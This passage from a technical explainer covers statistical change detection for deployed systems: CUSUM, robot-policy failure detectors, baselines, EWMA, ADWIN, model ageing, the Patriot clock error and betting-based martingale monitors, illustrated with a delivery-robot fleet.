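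4. Raise an alert when the total reaches a threshold, *h*.

The third step, the floor at zero, prevents a long run of good deliveries from delaying the detection of a new fault. A healthy robot's score averages −0.276 per delivery, so without the floor its total would be about −276 after 1,000 deliveries. If the camera then came loose, the total would take almost 500 more deliveries to reach a threshold of 11.5.

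Two formulas describe how the test performs. The first concerns the average run length, which is the average number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed:

**average run length ≥ e^*h***

This is because the ratio in the first step averages exactly 1 for a healthy robot: 0.02 × 15 + 0.98 × 0.714 = 1. Multiplying these ratios together is like repeatedly staking all one's money on a fair bet. A gambler who starts with £1 has at most a one in e^*h* chance of ever reaching £e^*h*. Each delivery can start a new run of evidence, like a new gambler with £1, so on average at least e^*h* deliveries pass before a gambler reaches £e^*h*.

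The second formula gives the detection delay:

**delay ≈ *h* ÷ average gain per observation after the change**

With *h* = 11.5, the calculation for the delivery fleet is as follows:

- **False alarms.** e^11.5 is about 98,700, so there is at most about one false alarm per 100,000 deliveries. The fleet makes 10,000 deliveries a day, which means at most about one false alarm in ten days.
- **Delay.** The faulty robot gains 0.30 × 2.708 − 0.70 × 0.336 = 0.577 per delivery on average. Detection therefore takes about 11.5 ÷ 0.577 = 20 deliveries, or two fifths of a day, during which about six parcels fail to arrive.

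The delay formula ignores two effects. The total rises in jumps of 2.708, so it usually overshoots the threshold, which lengthens the true delay. The floor at zero shortens the delay, because early successes after the fault cannot push the total below zero. In this example the effects almost cancel, and an exact calculation that tracks every possible value of the total also gives 20 deliveries.

The first formula gives only a lower bound, and the exact average run length here is much higher, at about 900,000 deliveries, or one false alarm every three months. The company could lower the threshold to 9.4 and still average more than 100,000 deliveries between false alarms, while detecting the loose camera in about 17 deliveries.

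A simpler rule is to raise an alert whenever a robot fails six times in a day. This rule takes about 20 deliveries to detect a camera that came loose overnight, the same delay as CUSUM, but it gives the fleet about one false alarm every ten days, about nine times as many as CUSUM. It also restarts its count each morning, so it loses the evidence from a fault that begins in the afternoon. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that no test with the same average run length between false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM, provided that the failure rates before and after the fault are known.

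In practice, the failure rate that a fault will cause is rarely known in advance. A CUSUM tuned to a 30% failure rate is slow to detect a robot that fails 10% of the time, because that robot's average score is slightly negative. Only a chance cluster of failures can set off the alert, which takes about 250 deliveries on average. With the same threshold, a test tuned to 10% would take about 136 deliveries for this robot and 27 for the robot whose loose camera makes it fail 30% of the time. It therefore makes sense to tune the test to the smallest fault worth catching.

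An error in the normal failure rate causes more trouble. If a wet day raises every healthy robot's failure rate to 6%, the test tuned to 30% will send about four false alerts that day. Some tests give guarantees without a known model of the failures, but they are slower.

### Robots that learn their movements

In many newer robots, a neural network called a policy turns camera images, and sometimes written instructions, directly into movements. Such a robot can drop a cup without any component reporting an error, and the possible failures are too varied to list in advance. Researchers have therefore built detectors that calculate a score at each moment of a task. The score should rise when the attempt is going wrong.

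They often set the limit on this score with conformal prediction. In the simplest form, they record successful attempts and choose a limit that, say, 95% of those attempts never cross. About 5% of later successes should then cause false alarms, provided conditions stay the same.

Xu and colleagues trained their detectors only on successful attempts, and scored each moment mostly by how unusual the camera images and the robot's position were. They tested four simulated tasks and two real ones, in which a two-armed robot folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing would score 50%. The best detector in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot, though choosing the best one afterwards makes these figures look better than they should.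 When the researchers crumpled the towel or changed its colour, alarm thresholds based on the original conditions sometimes flagged most attempts as failures.

Römer and colleagues combined a score for how unfamiliar the camera images are with a score for how widely the policy's proposed movements scatter when it plans the same step many times. The table gives averages over three simulated and two real tasks, and shows alert times as a share of the longest allowed attempt.

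| An alert requires | Limit | Failures detected | Successes flagged | Average time of alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | Varies during the task, strict | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both scores | Varies during the task, loose | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either score | Constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either score | Varies during the task, loose | 100% | 95% | 2% |

In the last row, the detector flags almost every attempt immediately, so its perfect detection rate is worthless. Even the rates in the first row would burden operators with false alarms when failures are rare. If 2% of 10,000 daily deliveries failed, a detector with those rates would raise 144 correct alerts and 1,568 false ones. Römer and colleagues deliberately included unfamiliar objects and starting positions, so routine work should cause fewer false alarms.

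*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel that has two parts. One detects erratic movement, and the other uses a vision-language model to detect when a robot moves smoothly but makes no progress. Sentinel raises an alert if either part detects a problem, which covers more kinds of failure but may also add false alarms.

Other detectors are trained on failures as well as successes. *SAFE* (2025) describes one that reads the internal numbers of the robot's policy, much as the introspective detector for road images did, and adds less than a millisecond to each step. Its developers recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 real tasks, such as closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth, and trained the detector on ten of the tasks. Its ranking score was 0.87 on those ten and 0.64 on the other three, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

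*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) later tested the same method on a real robot arm in harsher conditions, with clutter, different lighting and new objects. With one policy, the method's F1-score was 0.41, while a rule that always predicted failure scored 0.73. That rule is useless in practice because it also flags every success, but the comparison shows that the detector missed many failures. Training and calibrating the detector on varied scenes and reworded instructions raised its score to 0.54.

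Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, built a detector that uses the size of the robot's planned movements, how much each plan differs from the previous one, the elapsed time and a description of the task. It uses no images or internal numbers. They trained it in simulation and tested it on a different, real robot with two new tasks. It judged 11 of 24 attempts correctly, against five for the detector from *SAFE*. This was the best result of the three detectors they compared, but slightly below the average of 12 expected from tossing a coin.

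### Whether the alert comes before the failure

A detector can score well on these tests just by tracking how much time has passed. Many experiments stop an attempt when the robot succeeds but let a failing attempt run until a time limit, so any attempt that lasts long enough is probably a failure. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared Römer and colleagues' detector with a clock that used no sensors. The clock's balanced accuracy was similar or higher on four of the five tasks. On a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block, the clock scored 97% and the detector scored 71%.

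To confirm the cause, Li and colleagues ran 816 new attempts with another robot policy. Changing only the rule for when an attempt ended raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 50% (chance) to 96.5%.

The clock did no better on a measure that gives less credit for late alerts, which Römer and colleagues had proposed for this reason. Li and colleagues also compared attempts still running a quarter of the way through, when a clock cannot distinguish them. The detector beat chance on the sorting and stacking tasks, but not on the task with the T-shaped block. Li and colleagues conclude that useful early warning remains unproven.

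*SAFE* addresses this problem in its real-robot experiments by ending every attempt at a task after the same number of steps. People also watched videos of the failures and marked the moment when they would have taken over. The detector often raised an alert before that moment, and on one set of simulated tasks it predicted 40% of the failures after the first step. Little can have gone wrong by then, so the detector was probably recognising difficult tasks or starting positions. That could help a company decide which jobs to give a robot, but it is different from detecting a sudden failure.

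*LM-X* (2026) measures warning time from the first sustained alert to when a person judged that the failure had begun. Its detector looks for a sudden rise in the policy's uncertainty rather than a high level, because uncertainty stays high throughout some tasks. Across seven real tasks, with the alert threshold set to flag 10% of successful attempts, the average warning time was 1.54 seconds for a policy with broad earlier training and 0.93 seconds for one without it. A robot could stop itself in that time, but a remote operator would have too little time to read the alert.

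## Detecting slow drift

A slow decline is hard to detect because each step is smaller than the normal variation. If the delivery fleet's failure rate climbs from 2% to 3% over 100 days, the daily number of failed deliveries rises on average by one each day, while chance typically moves it by about 14 in either direction. A monitor therefore has to compare recent results with considerably older ones, rather than with the previous day's.

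### Fixed and moving baselines

A fixed baseline comes from one period, such as the fleet's first month of service, and stays the same until engineers replace it. A moving baseline covers a recent period, such as the last 30 days, and changes daily. Moving baselines are convenient because they adjust automatically to harmless changes, but they adjust just as readily to harmful ones.

The table covers the 100-day slide and the month after it, assuming the rate then stays at 3%. The figures are averages and leave out daily variation.

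| Day | Failures that day | Excess over fixed baseline | Excess over 30-day moving baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 230 | 30 | 15.5 |
| 60 | 260 | 60 | 15.5 |
| 100 | 300 | 100 | 15.5 |
| 130 | 300 | 100 | 0 |

Suppose the monitor raises an alert when a day's total is three standard deviations above the baseline, which at first means 42 extra failures. With the fixed baseline, the slide reaches that limit around day 42, and the monitor alerts on most days after that. With the moving baseline, the operator might see two or three alerts in the 100 days, each followed by days that look normal. A month after the slide ends, the moving baseline has risen to 3%, so that rate counts as normal. If the same slide took a year, daily failures would exceed the moving baseline by only about four.

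The company can keep both baselines. The moving one helps spot a sudden change since last week, and comparing it with the fixed one every month would reveal the gradual decline.

### Seasons and planned updates

Robots compared with a fixed baseline recorded in June will show a decline every December because of the weather, even if they are in perfect condition. Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier avoids this, but it requires at least a year of records, and after an unusually mild winter, the next winter's normal decline will look like a fault.

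Another option is to compare robots with each other on the same day. Borth and colleagues suggest this kind of comparison for automated cars: if a car detects fewer pedestrians than before, either the world has changed or the car has a problem, and data from other cars can help show which. If snow slows all 200 delivery robots, the 12 that slow down most may need a technician. But parts of the same age can wear out together, and then no robot stands out.

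Seasonal effects can also appear unexpectedly. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict flight delays and hospital waiting times, typically less than an hour ahead. Although the data showed no obvious seasons, some of the models' errors rose and fell over a 365-day cycle. In a test on weather data, the error of a model trained on three months of records was more strongly seasonal and peaked higher than that of the same type of model trained on a full year.

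Planned updates can look like drift too. If new software makes every robot take a second photo at the door, delivery times will rise overnight and stay higher. The company should record the date of each update so that staff can match it to the change. After checking that the update did no harm, it should start a new baseline but keep the old one. Ten updates that each add 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate would raise it from 2% to 3%, and a monitor that compared performance only with the newest baseline would never show the total increase.

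### Weighted averages and windows

An exponentially weighted moving average smooths out daily variation while giving recent days the most weight. Its rule is:

**new average = λ × latest observation + (1 − λ) × previous average**

An exponentially weighted moving average with a smoothing factor of λ = 0.1 gives today's figure a weight of 10%, yesterday's 9% and the day before's 8.1%. The monitor raises an alert when the average moves too far from a fixed target. Averaging reduces random variation, so this limit can be tighter than a limit on single days. For independent observations, the standard deviation of the average settles at √(λ ÷ (2 − λ)) times that of a single observation, or about 0.23 times when λ = 0.1.

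Suppose staff check 200 randomly chosen deliveries a day and normally find four failures, with a standard deviation of about two. A suitable limit for the running average is then about 5.3 failures a day. If the failure rate suddenly rises from 2% to 3%, the expected number rises to six a day, and the running average passes 5.3 in about ten days.

Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, calculated how long such schemes take to detect shifts of different sizes. The table gives the average number of observations before an alert, with each scheme's limit set to produce one false alarm per 500 observations on average.

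| Size of shift, in standard deviations | λ = 1 (no averaging) | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 374 | 170 | 106 | 84 |
| 0.5 | 201 | 48 | 31 | 29 |
| 1 | 55 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.5 |

A smaller λ detects small shifts much sooner but large ones slightly later. Lucas and Saccucci also describe a scheme that adds a limit on single observations to protect against both small and large shifts. Their figures are calculated for normally distributed observations, so they are only approximate for counts as low as four a day.

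A two-window comparison tests whether recent observations differ from an older set. Its main setting is window length. Short windows respond quickly to large changes but miss small ones. Each window needs about 4,400 deliveries to give an even chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3% at a threshold of three standard deviations. With very long windows of a million deliveries each, a rise from 2% to 2.06% would reach the same threshold, though it may not matter to anyone. Leest and colleagues cite practitioners' reports that such tests raise too many alerts when engineers set the thresholds without knowledge of the application. If the older window moves forward with the recent one, it becomes a moving baseline and can hide a slow decline.

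ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, varies the length of its window of observations. The window grows with each observation, and ADWIN repeatedly tests ways to split it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, ADWIN reports a change and discards the older part. The window therefore grows long in stable periods, which makes small changes detectable, and shrinks after a change.

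The user sets ADWIN's δ, which limits the probability of a false alarm at each check. A lower δ means fewer false alarms but longer delays. With δ at 0.002, a common default, and a long history of 2% failures, ADWIN needs roughly 5,000 deliveries at a 3% failure rate to report the change. It can detect a slow decline that a 30-day window would miss, because its window keeps growing until the difference is detectable. But it starts again from the new failure rate after each report, so a long decline may appear as several small changes that someone has to add up.

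### How long the fleet's decline takes to detect

The CUSUM test, which detected the loose camera in about 20 deliveries, can also detect a step in the failure rate from 2% to 3%. A failure now adds only 0.405 to the total, because it is 1.5 times as likely at the higher rate, and a success subtracts 0.010. At a 3% failure rate, the total rises by an average of 0.0022 per delivery, compared with 0.577 for the loose camera. With the threshold *h* still at 11.5, the delay is 11.5 ÷ 0.0022, or about 5,200 deliveries.

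How long this takes depends on how many outcomes the monitor receives:

- One robot makes 50 deliveries a day, so its own record takes about 104 days.
- The whole fleet makes 10,000, so the pooled record takes about half a day, provided that every outcome is known immediately.
- If the company has to rely on staff who check 200 deliveries a day, detection takes about 26 days.

The threshold of 11.5 guarantees an average of at least 100,000 observations between false alarms. The fleet makes that many deliveries in ten days, but the staff take 500 days to make that many checks. If the company accepts one false alarm every ten days, or every 2,000 checks, it can lower the threshold to 7.6, which reduces the delay to about 17 days.

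These figures are conservative, because the guarantee greatly overstates the number of false alarms when the change is this small. Each delivery provides so little evidence that the running total moves slowly, and runs that start one delivery apart have nearly the same outcome. At a threshold of 7.6, a closer approximation gives about 16 years between false alarms. The table shows how much sooner the company could detect the step if it used this approximation to set each threshold, again allowing one false alarm in ten days across the fleet.

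| What the monitor observes | Delay, threshold from the guarantee | Delay, threshold from the closer approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Each robot separately | 104 days | 39 days |
| All outcomes, pooled | Half a day | A fifth of a day |
| 200 checked deliveries a day | 17 days | 2.4 days |

The calculation overstates the speed of the pooled test because it assumes that each delivery fails independently, whereas rain affects every robot at once. A single wet day with a 3% failure rate would set off the test by midday. A company that wants to detect lasting changes has to allow for the weather or wait to see whether the rise in failures continues.

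Pooling also hides local faults, as with the loose camera. If four robots' failure rates rise from 2% to 12%, they add 20 failures to the usual 200. The fleet's rate rises to 2.2%, and the pooled test with a threshold of 11.5 takes roughly 100 days to raise an alert. Separate tests tuned to a 10% failure rate would detect each faulty robot in about two days. If a software update meanwhile cuts the other robots' failure rate to 1.8%, the pooled total stays at about 200, so the pooled record shows no sign of the faults.

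It therefore makes sense to test for drift across the whole fleet, in each robot, and in groups that share a depot, a district or a batch of parts. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a method for finding subgroups in which a machine-learning model's performance has fallen unusually far. It recommends deciding with experts in the field how large the subgroup and the fall must be to matter, since these choices determine what the test is designed to detect.

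All these delays are for a failure rate that jumps to 3% in one step. If the rate climbs to 3% over 100 days, the pooled test with a threshold of 11.5 typically takes about five weeks to raise an alert, instead of half a day. Until the rate passes about 2.5%, the average score per delivery is negative, so only a chance cluster of failures can set off an alert.

### How often models decline with age

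Vela and colleagues made an early attempt to measure how the performance of machine-learning models changes over time. They tested four standard types of model on each of 32 datasets, which covered weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices. For each of the 128 combinations, they simulated 20,000 deployments. In each simulation, they trained a model on one year of data up to a random date, then compared its error at a later date with its error at the start of deployment. Performance declined in 91% of the combinations.

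The researchers excluded datasets with abrupt changes and used only combinations of model and dataset that predicted reasonably well at first. Some models performed well for years, and others worsened gradually. One neural network was accurate for about a year before its error rose steeply, while a simpler model trained on the same data stayed accurate. In other cases the typical error remained low but the worst errors grew, so a monitor that tracked only the average error would have missed the problem.

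The 91% figure is a limited guide to systems in service. The deployments were simulated, the models were small by current standards, and all predicted numbers rather than, say, recognising objects. The figure also doesn't separate slight declines from severe ones. The 128 combinations are less varied than they sound, because 26 of the 32 datasets covered either US airports or large American companies' shares.

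Vela and colleagues argue that ageing is a separate phenomenon that changes in the data can trigger but not fully explain. Their results show that some models tolerate change better than others. But a model that nobody retrains stays the same, so a lasting rise in its error must come from a change in its inputs or in the correct answers, even if that change is hard to see in a graph.

Later studies also find that decline is common, though its speed varies widely. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) includes a test of a program that predicts which Stack Exchange questions will attract engagement. Over 52 weeks without retraining, its ranking score fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45, which is worse than chance. Retraining every quarter largely restored the score. In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), a medical study, the model that declined fastest was trained on a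 single year's records and lost 11.5% of its performance within two years when tested at another hospital system. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes a study of British heart surgery records from 2012 to 2019 that found strong evidence of decline in models that predict surgical risk.

A model's initial accuracy is a poor predictor of how much accuracy it will lose over time. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained networks to classify American school portraits taken between 1905 and 2013 as male or female. They trained each network on portraits up to a given year and tested it on later ones. The two most accurate networks scored nearly 93% on portraits from the latest period in their training data but lost about 14 percentage points on later years. The steadiest network lost only 7 points, but it started at 69%, so it was still less accurate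 than the other two on later years. These losses are averages over many future years, in some cases decades.

The pattern was similar for predicting star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews, but not for sorting scientific papers by subject, where most models performed almost equally well at first and lost about 3 points. Holzinger and Colletti also note that they did not match the networks for size. The smallest versions of several designs aged more slowly than the larger ones, so size may explain part of the difference.

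Engineers have tried to prevent ageing by estimating what a future model would look like. *Temporal Generalization* (Madaan, Chopra and Cho, 2025) tested several methods, such as averaging past versions of a model or extending the trend in its parameters. None consistently beat using the latest version. In one example, a news-summarising model last trained in January 2012 had about 30% higher perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, than one trained more recently.

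Most of this evidence comes from replaying old records, often from datasets that researchers chose because they expected change. It shows that decline is common enough to monitor for, but the delivery company can't use it to predict how quickly its own software's performance will decline.

### The Patriot clock error at Dhahran

Some faults grow simply because a system keeps running. On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the US General Accounting Office's report to Congress, traces the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

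After the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missile would appear next and processed only signals from that area, called the range gate. The prediction needed an accurate time. The system clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer lost a little precision when it converted the count for use in the calculation. The longer the battery had been running, the larger the error became:

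| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

A monitor that compared the shift with its value an hour earlier would have found the same difference of about 7 metres every time. Only a comparison with the correct position, or with the position just after a restart, would have shown the growing error.

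The Patriot's designers intended it to move often and run for only a few hours in one place, but in the Gulf War, batteries stayed in fixed positions for long periods. The system had no built-in data recorder. American commanders decided against external recorders because they feared that these might cause a shutdown, but Israeli commanders used them. On February 11, the US Army office responsible for the Patriot received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Officials there said the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. The shift grew in proportion to time, at 2.5% an hour, so it would reach 50% after 20 hours.

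GAO found that Army officials did not use the data to calculate how long a battery could run before tracking failed. They released corrected software on February 16. On February 21 they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but they did not say how long, because they assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for tracking to fail. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day. A 60-to-90-second restart every few hours would have prevented the failure.

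### From a trend to a forecast

The 20-hour limit is a simple forecast of remaining useful life, the time until a part or system can no longer do its job. If the decline is steady, the calculation is:

**remaining life = distance to the limit ÷ rate of decline**

Suppose a delivery robot's battery holds 84% of its original charge, loses one percentage point a month and needs at least 78% for the robot's longest route. The battery can support that route for about six more months. If the true rate of loss could be anywhere from 0.75 to 1.25 points a month, the time left could be anywhere from just under five months to eight. A company that wants to avoid stranded robots should plan for the shortest estimate.

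Wear is not always steady, and Borth and colleagues describe a more general formula in which the expected wear equals the present wear plus a rate multiplied by a power of time. A power of one gives a straight line. A higher power means that the wear speeds up, so a straight line through the early measurements would predict too long a life. Engineers can estimate the rate and the power from the physics of the part or from the records of similar parts that have worn out.

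Remaining life also depends on demand. If the battery needs 81% for the same route because of winter cold, it has three months left instead of six. Borth and colleagues therefore argue that safety-critical systems need more than a forecast for each part. They add the predicted wear of a car's camera lens, the uncertainty of that prediction, and the weather expected in the coming season to the Bayesian network they use for diagnosis. The network estimates how well the whole system will detect pedestrians and how likely it is to fail. Engineers can then replace the camera before the risk becomes unacceptable, without discarding it while it is still good enough.

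Such forecasts work best for physical wear, which does not reverse without a repair. A rise in failed deliveries caused by fallen leaves may end when someone sweeps the pavement, so extending the trend would predict failures that never happen. With learned models, a forecast can also miss a coming decline. One neural network in Vela and colleagues' study was accurate for a year before its error rose steeply, and a forecast based on that year would have missed the rise.

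## Keeping false alarms rare over months of continuous checking

A test that rarely gives a false alarm will still give many if a monitor repeats it often enough. Suppose the delivery company tests a healthy robot every evening, and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 97%. Across 200 such robots, the company should expect about 730 false alarms a year.

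Stricter tests reduce false alarms, but they miss more faults. To keep the total chance of a false alarm at 1% for the year, each evening's test can have only about a 0.003% chance of one. For a test that counts failures in 50 deliveries, this raises the limit from five failures a day to eight. A robot with a defect that makes it fail 10% of deliveries reaches five failures on about 57% of days, but eight on only 12%. The company also has to decide in advance how many tests it will run.

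### A lifetime limit or a long average run

Statisticians design detectors for continuous use around one of two guarantees. A lifetime limit caps the probability that a healthy system ever sets off an alert, however long the monitor runs. A minimum average run length, the guarantee that comes with the CUSUM test, sets a lower bound on the average time before a false alarm. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) explains that no detector can combine a lifetime limit below 100% with a finite average run length. If some healthy systems never set off an alert, the average is infinite, so a detector with a finite average is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

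Bhattacharyya and Ramdas consider a lifetime limit appropriate when a false alarm would be unacceptable, and an average run length when people can tolerate occasional false alarms. The delivery company might want a lifetime limit for an alert that halts the whole fleet, and an average run length for one that sends a technician to look at a single robot.

A detector can have a long average time to a false alarm and still raise many early ones. If it gives half of all healthy robots a false alarm on the first day and the other half one after 20 years, the average is still ten years. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas therefore add a condition to their own detector that the chance of a false alarm within the first *m* observations is at most *m* divided by the guaranteed average. If that average is 100,000 deliveries, the chance of a false alarm in a robot's first 1,000 deliveries is at most 1%.

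A lifetime limit also slows detection. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) prove in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* that under such a limit the detection delay must grow with the logarithm of the time before the change, even for a detector designed with full knowledge of how the data will look before and after. Detectors with an average-run-length guarantee can avoid this growth.

### Betting against "nothing has changed"

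One way to get a lifetime limit builds on the gambling comparison used earlier for CUSUM. A gambler starts with one unit of wealth and, before each delivery, bets that the robot fails more often than it should. If the robot is healthy, the bets are fair or unfavorable, so the gambler can't expect to profit. Great wealth is therefore evidence that something has changed.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use this rule:

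**new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (outcome − limit))**

The outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and the limit is the highest acceptable failure rate. λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor must choose before the outcome is known. With a limit of 2% and λ = 10, a failure multiplies wealth by 1 + 10 × 0.98 = 10.8, and a success multiplies it by 1 − 10 × 0.02 = 0.8. The bet is fair for a robot that fails 2% of the time, because 0.02 × 10.8 + 0.98 × 0.8 = 1.

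Here are six deliveries by a robot that has developed a fault:

| Delivery | Outcome | Wealth multiplied by | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 2 | Failure | 10.8 | 8.64 |
| 3 | Success | 0.8 | 6.91 |
| 4 | Failure | 10.8 | 74.65 |
| 5 | Success | 0.8 | 59.72 |
| 6 | Failure | 10.8 | 644.97 |

The monitor sends an alert when wealth reaches 100, which happens at the sixth delivery. For a healthy robot, the probability that wealth ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. This limit follows from Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939.

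The guarantee holds because the bets are fair and no gambler's balance can fall below zero. If 1,000 gamblers each start with £1, bet on a different healthy robot and stop if they reach £100, their expected total stays at £1,000. If more than ten reached £100 on average, those winners alone would have an expected total above £1,000, with no negative balances to offset it. This argument applies to any number of bets, so the guarantee still holds when the monitor checks after every delivery for years.

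### Testing the failure rate, with and without outcomes

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) applies related methods to machine-learning models whose predictions can be checked against correct answers, immediately or later. Its monitor calculates a lower bound on the model's average error since deployment and sends an alert when the bound exceeds the original error by more than a chosen tolerance. Harmless changes in the data therefore cause no alert. But this average responds slowly. If the fleet's failure rate is 2% for 100 days and then jumps to 3%, the average takes another 100 days to reach 2.5%.

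Timans and colleagues test the current error rate instead. Their method makes no assumption about how the data change and doesn't require observations to be independent, but it does need the correct answer after each decision. Their monitor bets nothing while the average of past outcomes is within the limit, and bets more as the average rises above it.

One experiment tested a monitor on software that flags images unlike its training data, while more such images were gradually mixed in. It covered about 100 cut-offs for how unusual an image must be to be flagged, with 50 runs for each. The monitor had to detect when total errors passed 10%, with at most a 10% chance of a false alarm. The table compares betting with an alert whenever the plain average error passes 10%.

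| Observations used | Average delay, plain average | Cut-offs with too many false alarms, plain average | Average delay, betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 408 | 4% | 563 |
| Last 200 | 180 | 4% | 355 |
| Last 50 | 77 | 71% | 349 |
| Last 10 | 37 | 73% | 394 |

The betting monitor raised no false alarms in this experiment. With short windows, the plain average appears much faster, partly because an alert before the errors passed 10% counts as a negative delay. Timans and colleagues found a similar pattern in records of a naval gas turbine whose compressor slowly decayed. The plain average raised some false alarms, especially with short windows, and the betting monitor was the fastest of the methods that stayed within the false-alarm limit.

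Outcomes often arrive too late for this kind of test. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) extended the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas to such cases. They train a second model to predict the first model's errors, then use labelled data to find a threshold above which a predicted error usually means the actual error is large. In service, the monitor tracks the share of inputs whose predicted error exceeds the threshold, and sends an alert if that share rises by more than chance would explain.

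The false-alarm guarantee requires that inputs that look difficult but cause no large error become no more common than they were in the labelled data. For the delivery fleet, dusk might violate this assumption if the second model predicts errors on dark images that the robots handle well. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in realistic tests. The method also misses harm that leaves the inputs unchanged, as in the apartment building example.

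Their largest test used US census data. They trained a model for each state and Puerto Rico to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied each model to the other places over five years. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alerts were false. A version that averaged the predicted errors detected only 1% of the harmful shifts. They counted any increase in error, however small, as harmful, which may explain some of the misses.

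### Conformal test martingales

The bets so far concern a failure rate. Conformal test martingales can detect many other kinds of change, and need no model of what normal data look like. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, like wealth in a fair game. For delivery times, the test has four steps:

1. Give each trip a score for how strange it is, such as the number of minutes by which it exceeded the predicted time.
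2. Rank the new score among the earlier ones. If the trip was later than 90% of them, its rank is 0.9. Break ties at random.
3. Bet on the rank. For example, multiply wealth by 1 + (rank − 0.5), which gives 1.4 for a rank of 0.9 and 0.6 for a rank of 0.1.
4. Send an alert when wealth reaches 100.

If nothing has changed, the latest trip is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The ranks then spread evenly between 0 and 1, the bets are fair, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. *Retrain or not retrain*, a 2021 paper by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, proposed using such tests to decide when a model in service needs retraining.

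The guarantee requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same observations is equally likely. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) explain this informally in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* by saying that no observation occupies a privileged position. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable, even though each card dealt affects which ones are left.

A standard conformal test will also detect harmless changes. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If more young adults come to the hospital, the mix of patients changes but the predictions remain good, because young adults are common in the training data and their risk is easy to predict. If the hospital starts seeing much older patients, or a new microbe affects children severely, the software needs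 attention.

WATCH runs two tests side by side. The first ranks only the inputs, such as patients' ages. When it detects a change, WATCH estimates how much more or less common each kind of patient has become and weights the older records to match. The second test ranks the prediction errors against these weighted records and sends an alert only if the errors are still unusual. If both tests detect a change, the inputs have probably shifted too much to adjust for; if only the error test does, the likely cause is concept drift. WATCH needs the correct answers to compute the errors, and a poor estimate of the weights can cause a false alarm.

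When the mix of patients in medical spending data changed harmlessly, the standard conformal test raised unnecessary alerts and WATCH did not. Prinster and colleagues also measured how quickly WATCH detects concept drift. The table gives the average delay, in observations, over 200 runs. "PR" is Podkopaev and Ramdas's method.

| Data | WATCH, 1% lifetime limit | PR, 1% lifetime limit | WATCH, average run of 20,000 | PR, average run of 20,000 |
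|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH needed only 14 to 34 extra observations here under the lifetime limit. It was about as fast as the standard conformal test, so its benefit is fewer unnecessary alerts.

### Changes after a long healthy period

A gambler who keeps betting while the robot is healthy goes broke. In the six-delivery example, the gambler's wealth typically shrinks by about 16% per delivery. If the robot's camera then works loose and its failure rate jumps to 30%, the gambler first has to win back those losses.

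The remedy is to divide the initial unit of wealth among many gamblers who start on different dates. Each keeps their share in cash until they start, so a gambler who starts just after the fault has lost nothing. That gambler's share is small, but it soon makes up for this because wealth grows exponentially once the bets are good. The table shows this for the robot with the loose camera, using the shares that Liu and colleagues recommend and an alert when total wealth reaches 100.

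| Healthy deliveries before the fault | Approximate delay, one gambler | Approximate delay, shared wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 320 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 3,100 | 35 |

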